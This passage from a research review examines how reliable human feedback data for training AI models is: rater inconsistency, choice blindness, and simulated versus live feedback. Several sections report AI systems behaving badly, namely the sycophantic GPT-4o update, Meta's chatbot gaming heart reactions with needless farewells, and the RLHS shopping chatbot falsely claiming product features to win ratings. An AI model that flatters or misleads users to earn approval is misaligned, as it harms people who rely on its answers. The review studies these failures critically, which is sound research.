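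People with higher ratios also tended to give lower harm ratings (r = −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgments tend to be more permissive. But the same correlation would appear if permissive people drew more distinctions within a theme while strict people rated nearly everything in it as harmful. In that case, the filter would remove a permissive point of view and leave a stricter dataset that looks more reliable.

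The researchers found that demographics, politics and psychological traits barely predicted inconsistency among the 97 raters they could analyse. This is some reassurance that filtering out inconsistent raters wouldn't exclude a particular demographic group, but it doesn't show that filtering is neutral between strict and permissive raters. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows yet whether filtering would improve a reward model. A fairer filter would use repeated prompts, and researchers would check whether the raters it removes have different views, on average, from those it keeps.

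One objection that Ghafouri and colleagues address is that a more elaborate statistical model could account for the inconsistency, for instance by giving each rater her own level of noise. They reply that different kinds of inconsistency need different treatment, since a non-attitude contains no information about values, while a constructed preference contains some if the wording stays fixed. This is a good argument against treating all inconsistency alike, but it doesn't rule out statistical models, because a model could make the distinction if it had repeated items to learn from.

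The researchers argue that inattention alone does not explain inconsistent ratings, because the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and depend on the wording and type of content. They answer the objection that testing costs too much by suggesting that a developer could repeat 5 to 8% of items. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They concede that it is still unclear how common these problems are in the data developers use and how much they affect the resulting models.

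### Choice blindness

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people notice when a researcher swaps their choice. Fifty participants from Prolific each picked the better AI answer in each of 20 pairs. After ten of the choices, a new page showed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked them to explain why they had picked it. Four of these ten pages showed the answer they had rejected.

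Participants pointed out the swap in only 18 of 200 cases (9%). One had chosen an answer about why people associate Lucifer with the planet Venus. When the page showed the answer they had rejected, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, they praised it for "specific and accurate information". In the original choice-blindness experiment, people choosing between photographs of faces noticed 13% of swaps.

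These results suggest that researchers shouldn't treat a written explanation as proof that the participant had that reason when choosing. This matters for studies that collect such explanations, as both OpenAI's and Meta's did. But several limits make it hard to conclude that participants had no preference:

- **Nobody chose twice.** The experiment tested whether people recognised the text they had picked. Someone can prefer one answer and, a second later, fail to remember which of two unfamiliar passages it was.
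- **Many pairs may have been near ties.** The pairs came from Anthropic's training data, and participants agreed with the original raters only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. People have less reason to remember which answer they picked if they barely preferred it.
- **Some people noticed and said nothing.** Nine participants never objected during the task but described the manipulation afterwards. They may have assumed it was a software error, or not wanted to contradict the researcher.
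- **The 200 cases come from 50 people.** All 18 detections came from 11 participants, so the margin of error is wider than for 200 independent cases. The main result would survive this, since 39 of the 50 participants missed all four swaps.

The explanations also suggest that many preferences survived the swap. Language models, with some manual checking, checked which of the two answers each explanation matched. 34.5% matched the answer the participant had originally chosen, and 21% matched the swapped answer on the screen. Most of the rest were too vague to classify, such as "Good response. I like it". So participants clearly adopted the swapped answer in about a fifth of cases, far fewer than the 91% in which they failed to report the swap.

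Wu argues that whether people secretly notice a swap makes no difference to training, because developers record only their choices. But in ordinary studies nobody swaps the answers, and participants' choices are recorded before they explain them. Failing to notice a swap therefore doesn't in itself introduce errors into the data. The result would be more worrying if participants later changed their choices to match what they had been told. Wu cites experiments where this happened with faces and voting intentions, but didn't test it with AI answers.

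### Asking the same people again

The best evidence on repeated judgments comes from research on kidney transplants. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues showed people pairs of imaginary patients and asked which should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in characteristics such as how long they had waited and how many years of life they would gain. Participants made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session included the same six pairs, with the patients and their characteristics reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise.

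In the larger of the two studies, with 52 people, participants made their usual choice at least 99% of the time when nearly everyone agreed on the right patient. On the three controversial pairs, they departed from their usual choice 12 to 14% of the time. Only five people made the same choice every time on all six pairs.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the test with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Responses departed from a person's usual choice 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. In this study, someone who chose by coin flip would score about 34 to 38% on this measure rather than 50%, because chance would usually lead them to pick one patient more often than the other. A score of 20% is therefore more than halfway to random choice, while 6% is quite stable.

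Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of the inconsistency. On the controversial pairs, Boerstler and colleagues found that people took longer when they departed from their usual choice. For one pair, these choices took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice. They also used each person's other choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to each characteristic. People were less consistent when these weights gave the two patients similar scores, as we would expect if they had real but nearly balanced preferences. Someone who chooses A 75% of the time has a weak preference for A, yet two of her choices will differ in 37.5% of cases.

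Some of the change may have been deliberate. Keswani and colleagues found that many participants relied on fewer characteristics as the sessions went on, which could mean that they were tired or that they had worked out what mattered to them. A developer would want to ignore the first kind of change and follow the second, but can't tell them apart from the choices alone. The researchers recommend asking people for their reasons, although Wu's results suggest treating those reasons with caution.

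Both studies probably understate how unstable responses are in the general population, because the least committed participants dropped out. Of the 1,227 people in the second study who passed all attention checks, only a third completed three sessions. It is also unclear how well the figures apply to judgments of AI answers. Choosing between patients is unfamiliar and morally difficult, which should make responses less stable, but a short list of characteristics is easier to compare than two passages of text.

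*PRISM-X* covers a much longer period, from November 2023 to September 2025. Returning participants saw their original statement about how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. This is impressive, given that the share who used language models daily had grown from 5.3% to 32.3%. But it is easier to agree with one's own words than to write the same thing again from scratch, and 46.8% edited their statement when given the chance. *PRISM-X* calls the edits small, at 121 characters on average, but the original PRISM statements averaged only about 40 words.

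The participants didn't score their old answers again, so the study can't show whether contextual preferences were equally stable. The personalized models mentioned earlier offer some indirect evidence. Two years after giving their ratings, people scored conversations with a model trained on those ratings 1.46 points higher out of 100 than conversations with a model trained on everyone's, so the ratings still contained a little information about them as individuals. The gain may be small because individual preferences had changed, because people mostly like the same things, or because each person had too few conversations to learn from.

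*PRISM-X* also measured how consistent people's preferences were within a few minutes. After talking to four models, participants both ranked them and scored them from 0 to 100. The highest-scored model was also ranked first in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% expected by chance. The same person gave both the score and the ranking, unlike in the comparison described earlier, so disagreement between people can't explain why the favourite changed in nearly a third of trials. Some of these changes may come from near ties or from the switch between ranking and scoring.

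### Inattentive and AI-generated responses

Some responses don't reflect the participant's own judgment. In the larger kidney study, 13% of participants failed at least one attention check. Boerstler and colleagues checked attention with patients who would supposedly lose years of life from a transplant, whom no attentive participant should choose. A feedback study could use an answer that only repeats the question for the same purpose. Such checks catch people who don't read but miss people who read carefully and have no opinion, so a study that excludes every careless participant can still contain many non-attitudes.

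Participants can also have a chatbot respond for them. Westwood (2025) built an AI system that completes surveys, and reports in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* that its answers are coherent and plausible enough to pass quality checks. This doesn't show how often participants use such systems. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and others overstate the danger and confuse several risks.

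Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports a 2026 study that found text a person probably hadn't written in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 survey responses from 12 companies, and in about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. Prolific, which has a commercial interest in the result, funded the study and built the detection tool, and one of Rothschild's co-authors works there. Independent researchers should check the low figure, especially since a detector can miss AI text.

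Whether 1% or 16% of responses come from AI can change which answer wins. Suppose 45% of real participants prefer answer A, and every AI respondent picks A. With 1% AI responses, A gets 45.6% of the choices and loses, but with 16% it gets 53.8% and wins. Consistency tests may not help, because an AI respondent could make the same choice every time. A filter that keeps the most consistent respondents might even give AI responses more influence. Researchers can make cheating harder by preventing people from pasting text, as Wu did, but participants can still follow a chatbot's advice about which button to click.

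### When averages of unstable responses are still informative

Random errors make a majority look smaller without reversing it. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B, and everyone picks the answer they don't prefer 15% of the time. The share choosing A is then:

0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.15 = 64%

With enough participants, the researcher will still find that most people prefer A. She can also estimate the error rate by repeating some comparisons. If people make errors 15% of the time, a person's two choices will agree in 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of cases. She can work backwards from that figure to the error rate, then use the error rate to recover the original 70%, provided that everyone makes errors equally often and doesn't just remember their first choice.

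Non-attitudes similarly distort the results if people without a view choose at random, pulling the split toward 50%. If 40% of participants have no view and 70% of the others prefer A, A gets 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 62% of the choices.

Ratings can also be unstable for individuals but stable on average. In one of PluriHarms's equivalent pairs, two questions about finding security flaws in an app, about 22% of people rated the questions more than 30 points apart. The averages were still almost identical, at 48.2 and 49.3, because some people rated the first question higher and others the second. For the two nuclear reactor prompts, a similar share (24%) gave very different ratings, but most of the differences must have gone the same way, since the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Recruiting more raters would only have measured this effect of wording more precisely. To cancel it out, the researchers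 would have needed to average over many wordings.

Averaging responses can give the wrong result when people without a view share a habit. Suppose 60% of participants have a view, and 60% of them prefer the shorter of two answers. The other 40% have no view, and 80% of them pick the longer answer because it looks more thorough. The longer answer then gets 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 56% of the choices, although most people with a view prefer the shorter one. Repeating the comparison wouldn't reveal this, because people who always pick the longer answer would pick it again. The researcher would have to make the answers equally long or let people say they have no preference.

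It also matters which comparisons contain the errors. Wu trained reward models on data with some choices reversed. When 10% of choices were reversed at random, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. But when Wu reversed the 30% of choices where the two answers were closest in quality, the models learned almost nothing useful. Reversing the 30% with the clearest winners did much less harm. People are least stable on close calls, so their errors may do more harm than random ones. But Wu reversed every close call, whereas a person who can't decide would pick the better answer about half the time.

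Even random errors can distort comparisons between groups. Suppose 80% of people in two countries prefer A, but participants make errors 5% of the time in one country and 25% of the time in the other, perhaps because they are reading in a second language. A gets 77% of the choices in the first country and 65% in the second. A researcher could easily report this gap as a cultural difference.

Repeating items would reveal the problem, since people would make the same choice both times in about 90% of cases in the first country and 62% in the second. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person to judge an individual's consistency, which is impractical in a study with 20 comparisons. But two repeats from each of 500 people per country would be enough to show that one group is much less consistent than the other.

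## How does simulated feedback differ from feedback given in real use?

Participants in simulated feedback experiments usually judge answers to someone else's question, and they lose nothing if the answer is wrong. Users of a deployed chatbot have a real question and a stake in the answer, but few leave feedback, and they sometimes reward answers that serve them badly. Researchers can therefore learn from comparing simulated and live feedback, but they can't assume the live feedback is right when the two disagree.

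The table compares typical cases. Individual studies can differ, as PRISM did by having participants write their own prompts.

| | Simulated feedback | Training feedback | Live feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who responds | A recruited sample of the public | Contractors chosen by the developer or its supplier | Users who choose to respond |
| Whose question | Usually the researcher's | Usually the developer's or another user's | Their own |
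| What they stand to gain or lose | A fixed payment | Pay and perhaps further work | The success of whatever they needed the answer for |
| What they can check | Mostly just the text | The text, and whether it follows the guidelines | Whether the answer works when they try it |
| When they judge | Right after reading | Right after reading | Mostly right after reading, sometimes after acting on it |
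| What they can express | Whatever the researcher asks about | Whatever the guidelines ask about | A click, a short comment or a complaint in the next message |

### How developers choose and instruct raters

Some influential models were trained on feedback from very few people. According to the lecture slides *Preference Annotation & RLHF* (2025), about 40 screened contractors supplied the judgments for InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022. They ranked four to nine outputs per prompt, following explicit guidelines on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness.

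A poll of 40 randomly chosen people has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points for a result of 50%. Contractors aren't a random sample of any population, so there is no such margin to calculate for them. Collecting more judgments from each contractor would measure their views more precisely, but wouldn't bring those views closer to the public's.

Kreuter, D'Alonzo and Booth examined how far industry practice meets the standards of survey research. They read OpenAI's technical reports, system cards and product documentation from 2017 onwards, focusing on how developers select and instruct raters. They conclude that RLHF falls short in defining the population, ensuring that the task measures what it should, and combining and interpreting the responses. Developers tell raters in advance what good behaviour means, then filter out disagreements or reduce them to one verdict.

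If the guidelines forbid taking sides on abortion, a 95% preference for the neutral answer mainly shows that the raters understood the rule. Kreuter and her co-authors therefore also compare RLHF to content moderation, in which workers decide what to allow under a company's policy.

A developer could reply that it hired raters to improve a product and never claimed to be running a poll. That defence is reasonable when raters check code, because a random member of the public would be little help. It is weaker on contested questions, especially if the developer describes the result as alignment with human values. Outsiders can't tell from public documents whether a company selects raters badly or selects them well and doesn't publish how. Kreuter and her co-authors consider current disclosure insufficient for outsiders to judge.

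Simulated feedback experiments can do better on both points because researchers can sample a defined population and let participants apply their own standards, as PRISM did.

### Who gives live feedback, and what the buttons allow

Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) argue in *Constraining Participation* that the main problem with live feedback is that the interface limits what people can express. They surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and analysed ChatGPT's feedback features at the time. They were looking for people who had given feedback, so their figures describe those people and not users in general.

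Of the respondents, 76% had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, 63% had said whether a regenerated answer was better than the original, and 29% had written a comment. More than three quarters were under 35, 63% were men, and 21% worked or had worked in AI or data science. Part of this imbalance arose because the researchers recruited through AI forums and their own social media accounts, among other channels. The 78 respondents who had used none of the three features most often said this was because they hadn't known about them.

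Only people who use ChatGPT can give feedback through its feedback buttons, which excludes someone who avoids it because of its effects on education. Users also couldn't change their feedback later, for example if they gave a thumbs-up to a recipe and then found that it didn't work. The comment window had checkboxes based on the developers' own categories of helpful, honest and harmless.

The 152 people who had written comments mostly wanted to contribute to AI development, comment on their particular use or report a fault. They were least often motivated by a social or ethical concern, even though OpenAI had asked for feedback on harmful outputs when it launched ChatGPT. Cooper and Zafiroglu think the design of the feedback features steers people towards commenting on performance. Many respondents also had a technical background, which could be another reason.

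The most common motive for giving live feedback is to improve AI. People with this motive are already acting as trainers, so the role effects found in experiments may also be present in some live feedback. If simulated and live feedback agree, researchers would have to consider whether both came from people acting as trainers.

In real use, people give feedback on only a tiny share of answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the Meta AI chatbot, where users can hold down on a message to add a heart, called a Love Reaction. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one. The hearts were concentrated in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a conversation on a friendly note.

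A low response rate distorts feedback most when satisfied and dissatisfied people respond at different rates. Suppose 800 of 1,000 users like an answer and 200 dislike it. If 1% of the satisfied users click thumbs-up and 5% of the dissatisfied ones click thumbs-down, the developer sees 8 positive and 10 negative responses, which is 44% approval when the true figure is 80%. Having a million users would not correct the error, because the same response rates would still produce 44%. Simulated feedback experiments remove this bias by requiring every participant to respond, although people still choose whether to join the study.

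### Feedback in conversation logs

Users also show what they think of an answer in their next message. Someone who writes "That's wrong, the meeting is on Tuesday" gives more detailed feedback than a thumbs-down does. Researchers have looked for such messages in WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their logs.

Studies disagree about how much feedback real conversations contain. *WildReward* (2026) reports that in a sample of 10,000 exchanges, about 82% of users' next messages expressed no explicit feedback and 17% were negative, which leaves about 1% for praise. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every follow-up message in 34 WildChat conversations and found feedback in about nine out of ten.

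The two figures probably differ mainly because the studies counted different things. Liu and colleagues treated a rephrased request or a request for missing information as negative feedback. *WildReward* classed messages without an explicit verdict as neutral, and 14% of those were follow-up questions that might contain an implicit verdict. Most messages in the smaller sample also come from long conversations, which people may continue because they haven't yet got what they want. Neither figure covers users who read an answer and left, whether they were happy with it or had given up.

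Researchers can't always tell from a follow-up request whether the user liked the output. A user who asks a chatbot to label the y-axis of a chart may be disappointed with the chart, or may like it enough to keep working on it. Liu and colleagues' annotators agreed reasonably well with each other (0.70, where chance would give 0), but the language model the team used to analyse larger samples did much worse. On complete conversations, it found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged weren't feedback.

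With that caution, their larger analysis suggests that some praise is misleading. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When the researchers read examples, they found users congratulating a model for fulfilling a request it should have refused, and in some cases encouraging it to go further. This was most noticeable in logs from Chatbot Arena, a site where people test models. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise were higher in quality than average, so praise can mean different things on different platforms.

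Complaints can also be misleading. *WildReward* gives the example of a user who objects when a model correctly refuses a sensitive request. Such cases don't seem to dominate the logs, since Liu and colleagues found refusals in fewer than 3% of answers, at similar rates with and without a user complaint. But 1,000 answers with a refusal rate of 2.5% contain only 25 refusals, so the study could have missed a moderate difference between the two rates.

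In one test directly relevant to simulated feedback, a stronger model answered requests from the Chatbot Arena logs that had led to complaints. It answered each request twice, once from the request alone and once with the complaint to guide it. A reward model then compared the two answers. It preferred the guided answer 48% of the time when given the complaint, but 19% of the time when given only the original request.

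The reward model stood in for human judges, who might have reacted differently. Still, participants in a simulated feedback experiment are in much the same position as a judge who sees only the request. They don't know what the user wanted but forgot to mention, so they may mark down the answer she would have preferred. Researchers could reduce the problem by giving participants a short description of the user's situation, or by having them bring their own questions.

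### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was too sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the company's account of what went wrong.

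The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One of them added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback can favour agreeable answers and that this probably amplified the shift.

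Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product by giving them to different users. The small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than sycophancy. The release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model despite the testers' unease because the evaluation and A/B test results were favourable.

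By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. It has since said it will treat such problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good.

OpenAI's first post on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. That is plausible and fits the experiments in which people rated flattering answers more highly. But OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it hasn't published a comparison of the same update with and without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from that data rather than from the other changes.

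User feedback also helped OpenAI discover the problem. Users can reward a sycophantic answer and still notice the pattern later, because sycophancy is easier to see across many answers than in the single one that a thumbs-up rates. A user may enjoy hearing that her business plan is excellent and become suspicious only when the model praises her next four plans too.

Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, analysed Reddit posts and comments from the second half of 2025. Some users had proposed bad ideas to see whether ChatGPT would object, and others had asked several chatbots the same question or reworded it to see whether the answer changed. Feedback given with a single click can't convey what such a test reveals. Other users, including some dealing with trauma or isolation, actively wanted the chatbot's affirmation.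 Noshin and colleagues searched for posts about sycophancy, so their data can't show how common either group is.

### When live feedback rewards the wrong thing

At Meta, Han and colleagues tested the effects of training a chatbot on live feedback. They built a reward model that predicted whether a message would receive a heart reaction, then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight this prediction had alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned users to one of the versions, and each version received at least a million prompts.

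| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.7% |
| Moderate | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| High | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot became more cheerful, and the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye in every message, even when the user hadn't finished. People tend to add hearts at the end of a conversation, so the reward model had learned to associate farewells with approval. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

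The helpfulness score came from a reward model trained on expert annotators' choices, so the chatbot got worse by the annotators' standard as it improved on live feedback. The experiment can't show which standard was closer to what users wanted overall, but the needless goodbyes suggest that hearts measured something narrower than satisfaction.

The 28% increase is also small in absolute terms, from 100 to about 128 messages with a heart per 100,000. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be active a week later. In their data, adding hearts to a further 10% of messages was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. An increase of 0.028 percentage points would therefore imply almost no change in how many people stay, even if giving hearts caused them to. It may not, since people who already like a chatbot have reason both to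 add hearts and to come back.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used automated tools to search conversations with Claude for more serious failures, which could distort a user's beliefs, replace her value judgments or lead her to act against her values. For example, Claude might confirm a user's belief that strangers are persecuting her, or write every message she sends to a partner. The most common type of severe case occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In data from users who had submitted feedback, conversations with a moderate or severe risk of these failures had a higher thumbs-up rate than the baseline.

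Users may like such answers because they are pleasant, despite being harmful, or because users sincerely want to hand over a decision. Sharma and colleagues leave both possibilities open. The topic may also affect feedback, since the risky conversations were concentrated in areas such as relationships and health, and people at Meta were especially likely to add hearts in emotional conversations. To separate the effect of topic from the effect of risk, researchers would need to compare risky and harmless conversations about the same subject.

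### Judging before and after the consequences

Some users in the Claude data changed their minds about an answer after acting on it. They had sent messages that Claude had written or coached them on, then told Claude that they regretted sending them and that the words hadn't sounded like them. If they had rated the draft when they first read it, they might well have given it a thumbs-up.

*RLHS* tested how much the timing of feedback matters by training two versions of a shopping chatbot. A language model played the customer and judged the chatbot. For one version, it gave its judgment right after the conversation. For the other, it first learned whether the product met the customer's needs, and the researchers call this hindsight feedback. Both versions of the chatbot could see the products' features, but the customer couldn't.

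The researchers then recruited 200 people on Prolific to shop with one version or the other. Each had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could ask the chatbot about that feature and the price before deciding whether to buy. They rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

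| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

A customer's benefit was −1 if they bought a product that didn't meet the requirement and 0 if they bought nothing. If the product was suitable, the benefit was the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scored 0.8. On average, customers of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback would have been better off buying nothing.

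The two chatbots looked equally good on the first ratings alone, which are the kind of rating most simulated feedback experiments collect. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, these ratings had no detectable relationship with how much customers benefited. One reason is that the chatbot sometimes claimed that a product had a feature it lacked, and customers had no way to check.

The result is convincing for this setting, which was designed to make the problem visible. Participants spent none of their own money, and they learned the outcome from a message instead of from using the product. Just before rating the chatbot again, they were told that it had misled them, which made the sensible rating fairly obvious. A language model also supplied the feedback used for training, so the study doesn't show how quickly a chatbot would learn to mislead from real customers' feedback.

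Hindsight also helps only if people find out what happened. A shopper can see that her television isn't 8K, but no later event will show which answer to a question about abortion was correct. Even people who do find out may misread the consequences. Most of the Claude users who had adopted a false belief and acted on it still believed it afterwards, despite financial losses and damaged relationships in some cases. They might have rated the chatbot highly both before and after they acted.

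For practical advice, researchers could add a second rating to a simulated feedback experiment with little extra work. Participants would score each answer, learn how its advice turned out, and score it again. If the ranking of the answers changed, the researchers would know that the first scores measured how convincing the answers were more than how useful they were.

### Do hypothetical choices predict real ones?

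*Validating Vignette and Conjoint Survey Experiments Against Real-World Behavior* (2015) describes a rare check of survey experiments against real decisions. Some Swiss municipalities used to hold referendums on whether individual immigrants should become citizens, and voters received a leaflet describing each applicant. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto presented Swiss respondents with invented applicants who had the same kinds of characteristics, such as country of origin and education, and compared how much each characteristic mattered in the survey and in the referendums.

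In the best survey design, respondents compared two applicants side by side, and the results came within about two percentage points of the real effects on average. This is encouraging for pairwise comparisons of AI answers because it suggests that people can reproduce the pattern of their real choices even when their answers have no consequences.

Research on what people would pay is less encouraging. Economists ask some people what they would pay for something, have others actually pay, and call the difference between the amounts hypothetical bias. Murphy, Allen and colleagues combined 28 such studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (2005). In the median comparison, hypothetical amounts were 1.35 times the real ones, and in some they were many times higher.

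These findings are compatible because the Swiss study measured how much one characteristic matters compared with another, while the payment studies measured an overall level. If everyone exaggerates by 35%, a person who would pay $10 for one thing and $20 for another will say $13.50 and $27, so the order stays the same. By analogy, a simulated feedback experiment might identify which of two answers people prefer in real use but overestimate how many people would reward either of them.

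But AI answers differ from both cases in ways that could matter. Swiss voters decided from a short written description, which a survey can copy almost exactly. A chatbot user reads an answer because she needs it, can ask a follow-up question, and may return every day for a year. A survey that shows her two finished answers leaves most of this out. The referendum result also affected voters no more than their neighbours, whereas a user bears the consequences of bad advice herself.

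Hypothetical bias arises largely because people can name an amount without having to pay it. Users don't pay for each answer, and giving a thumbs-up is as easy for them as it is for a participant in a study. They risk something only later, if they rely on the answer. We therefore can't apply the factor of 1.35 to ratings, or even be sure that simulated feedback is too generous. A participant who doesn't need the answer might judge its style more harshly than a user who is relieved to have it.

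### The missing test

A direct test would randomly assign people to give either simulated or consequential feedback on the same prompts, then follow them as they use an AI system. Suppose one assistant tends to take the user's side and another tends to challenge her. Participants read both assistants' answers to a set of everyday questions and pick the assistant they prefer.

The researchers tell half of the participants that their choice is only for research. They tell the other half that their choice will probably decide which assistant they use for the next month, and for three quarters of that half it does. Everyone else is assigned an assistant at random. The rest of the instructions are identical, so that one group isn't choosing for the public while the other chooses for itself.

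The researchers would first check whether hypothetical choices differ from choices that count. If 60% of people pick the agreeable assistant when the choice is hypothetical and 55% do when it counts, the researchers would need about 1,530 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

The second result would be whether the choices predict satisfaction a month later. Because chance decides who gets the assistant they picked, the researchers can compare people who did with people who didn't. The averages on a ten-point scale might look like this:

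| | Got the assistant they picked | Got the other one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice for research only | 6.3 | 6.1 | 0.2 |
| Choice that counted | 6.6 | 6.0 | 0.6 |

In this invented example, people in both groups benefit from getting the assistant they picked, but the consequential choices are a much better guide to which assistant suits people over time. If both differences were 0.6, researchers could use the cheaper hypothetical version with more confidence. If both were close to zero, researchers would learn little even from consequential choices. The researchers should also record how often people use the assistant and whether they regret following its advice, because someone can remain satisfied with an assistant that misleads her.

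No published study seems to have done all of this. Meta's A/B test comes closest for feedback from real use. Han and colleagues found that their reward model's scores on a fixed set of prompts had a 0.95 correlation with the change in hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. But the model had learned from live reactions and was predicting more of them, so the result doesn't show how well simulated feedback would have done. *RLHS* has ratings from the same people before and after an outcome, but only for imaginary purchases. *PRISM-X* followed people for two years, but collected all its ratings inside a study.

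A developer could run a partial version without a new assistant. When users choose between two answers, the developer could ask some of them for permission to show the same question and answers to a sample of the public. If members of the public agreed with each other 65% of the time but with the original users only 55% of the time, the users would seem to know or want something that outsiders can't see. This would measure the effect of judging someone else's question. It couldn't show whether the users had chosen well, so the developer would also need to ask them again after they had acted on the answer.
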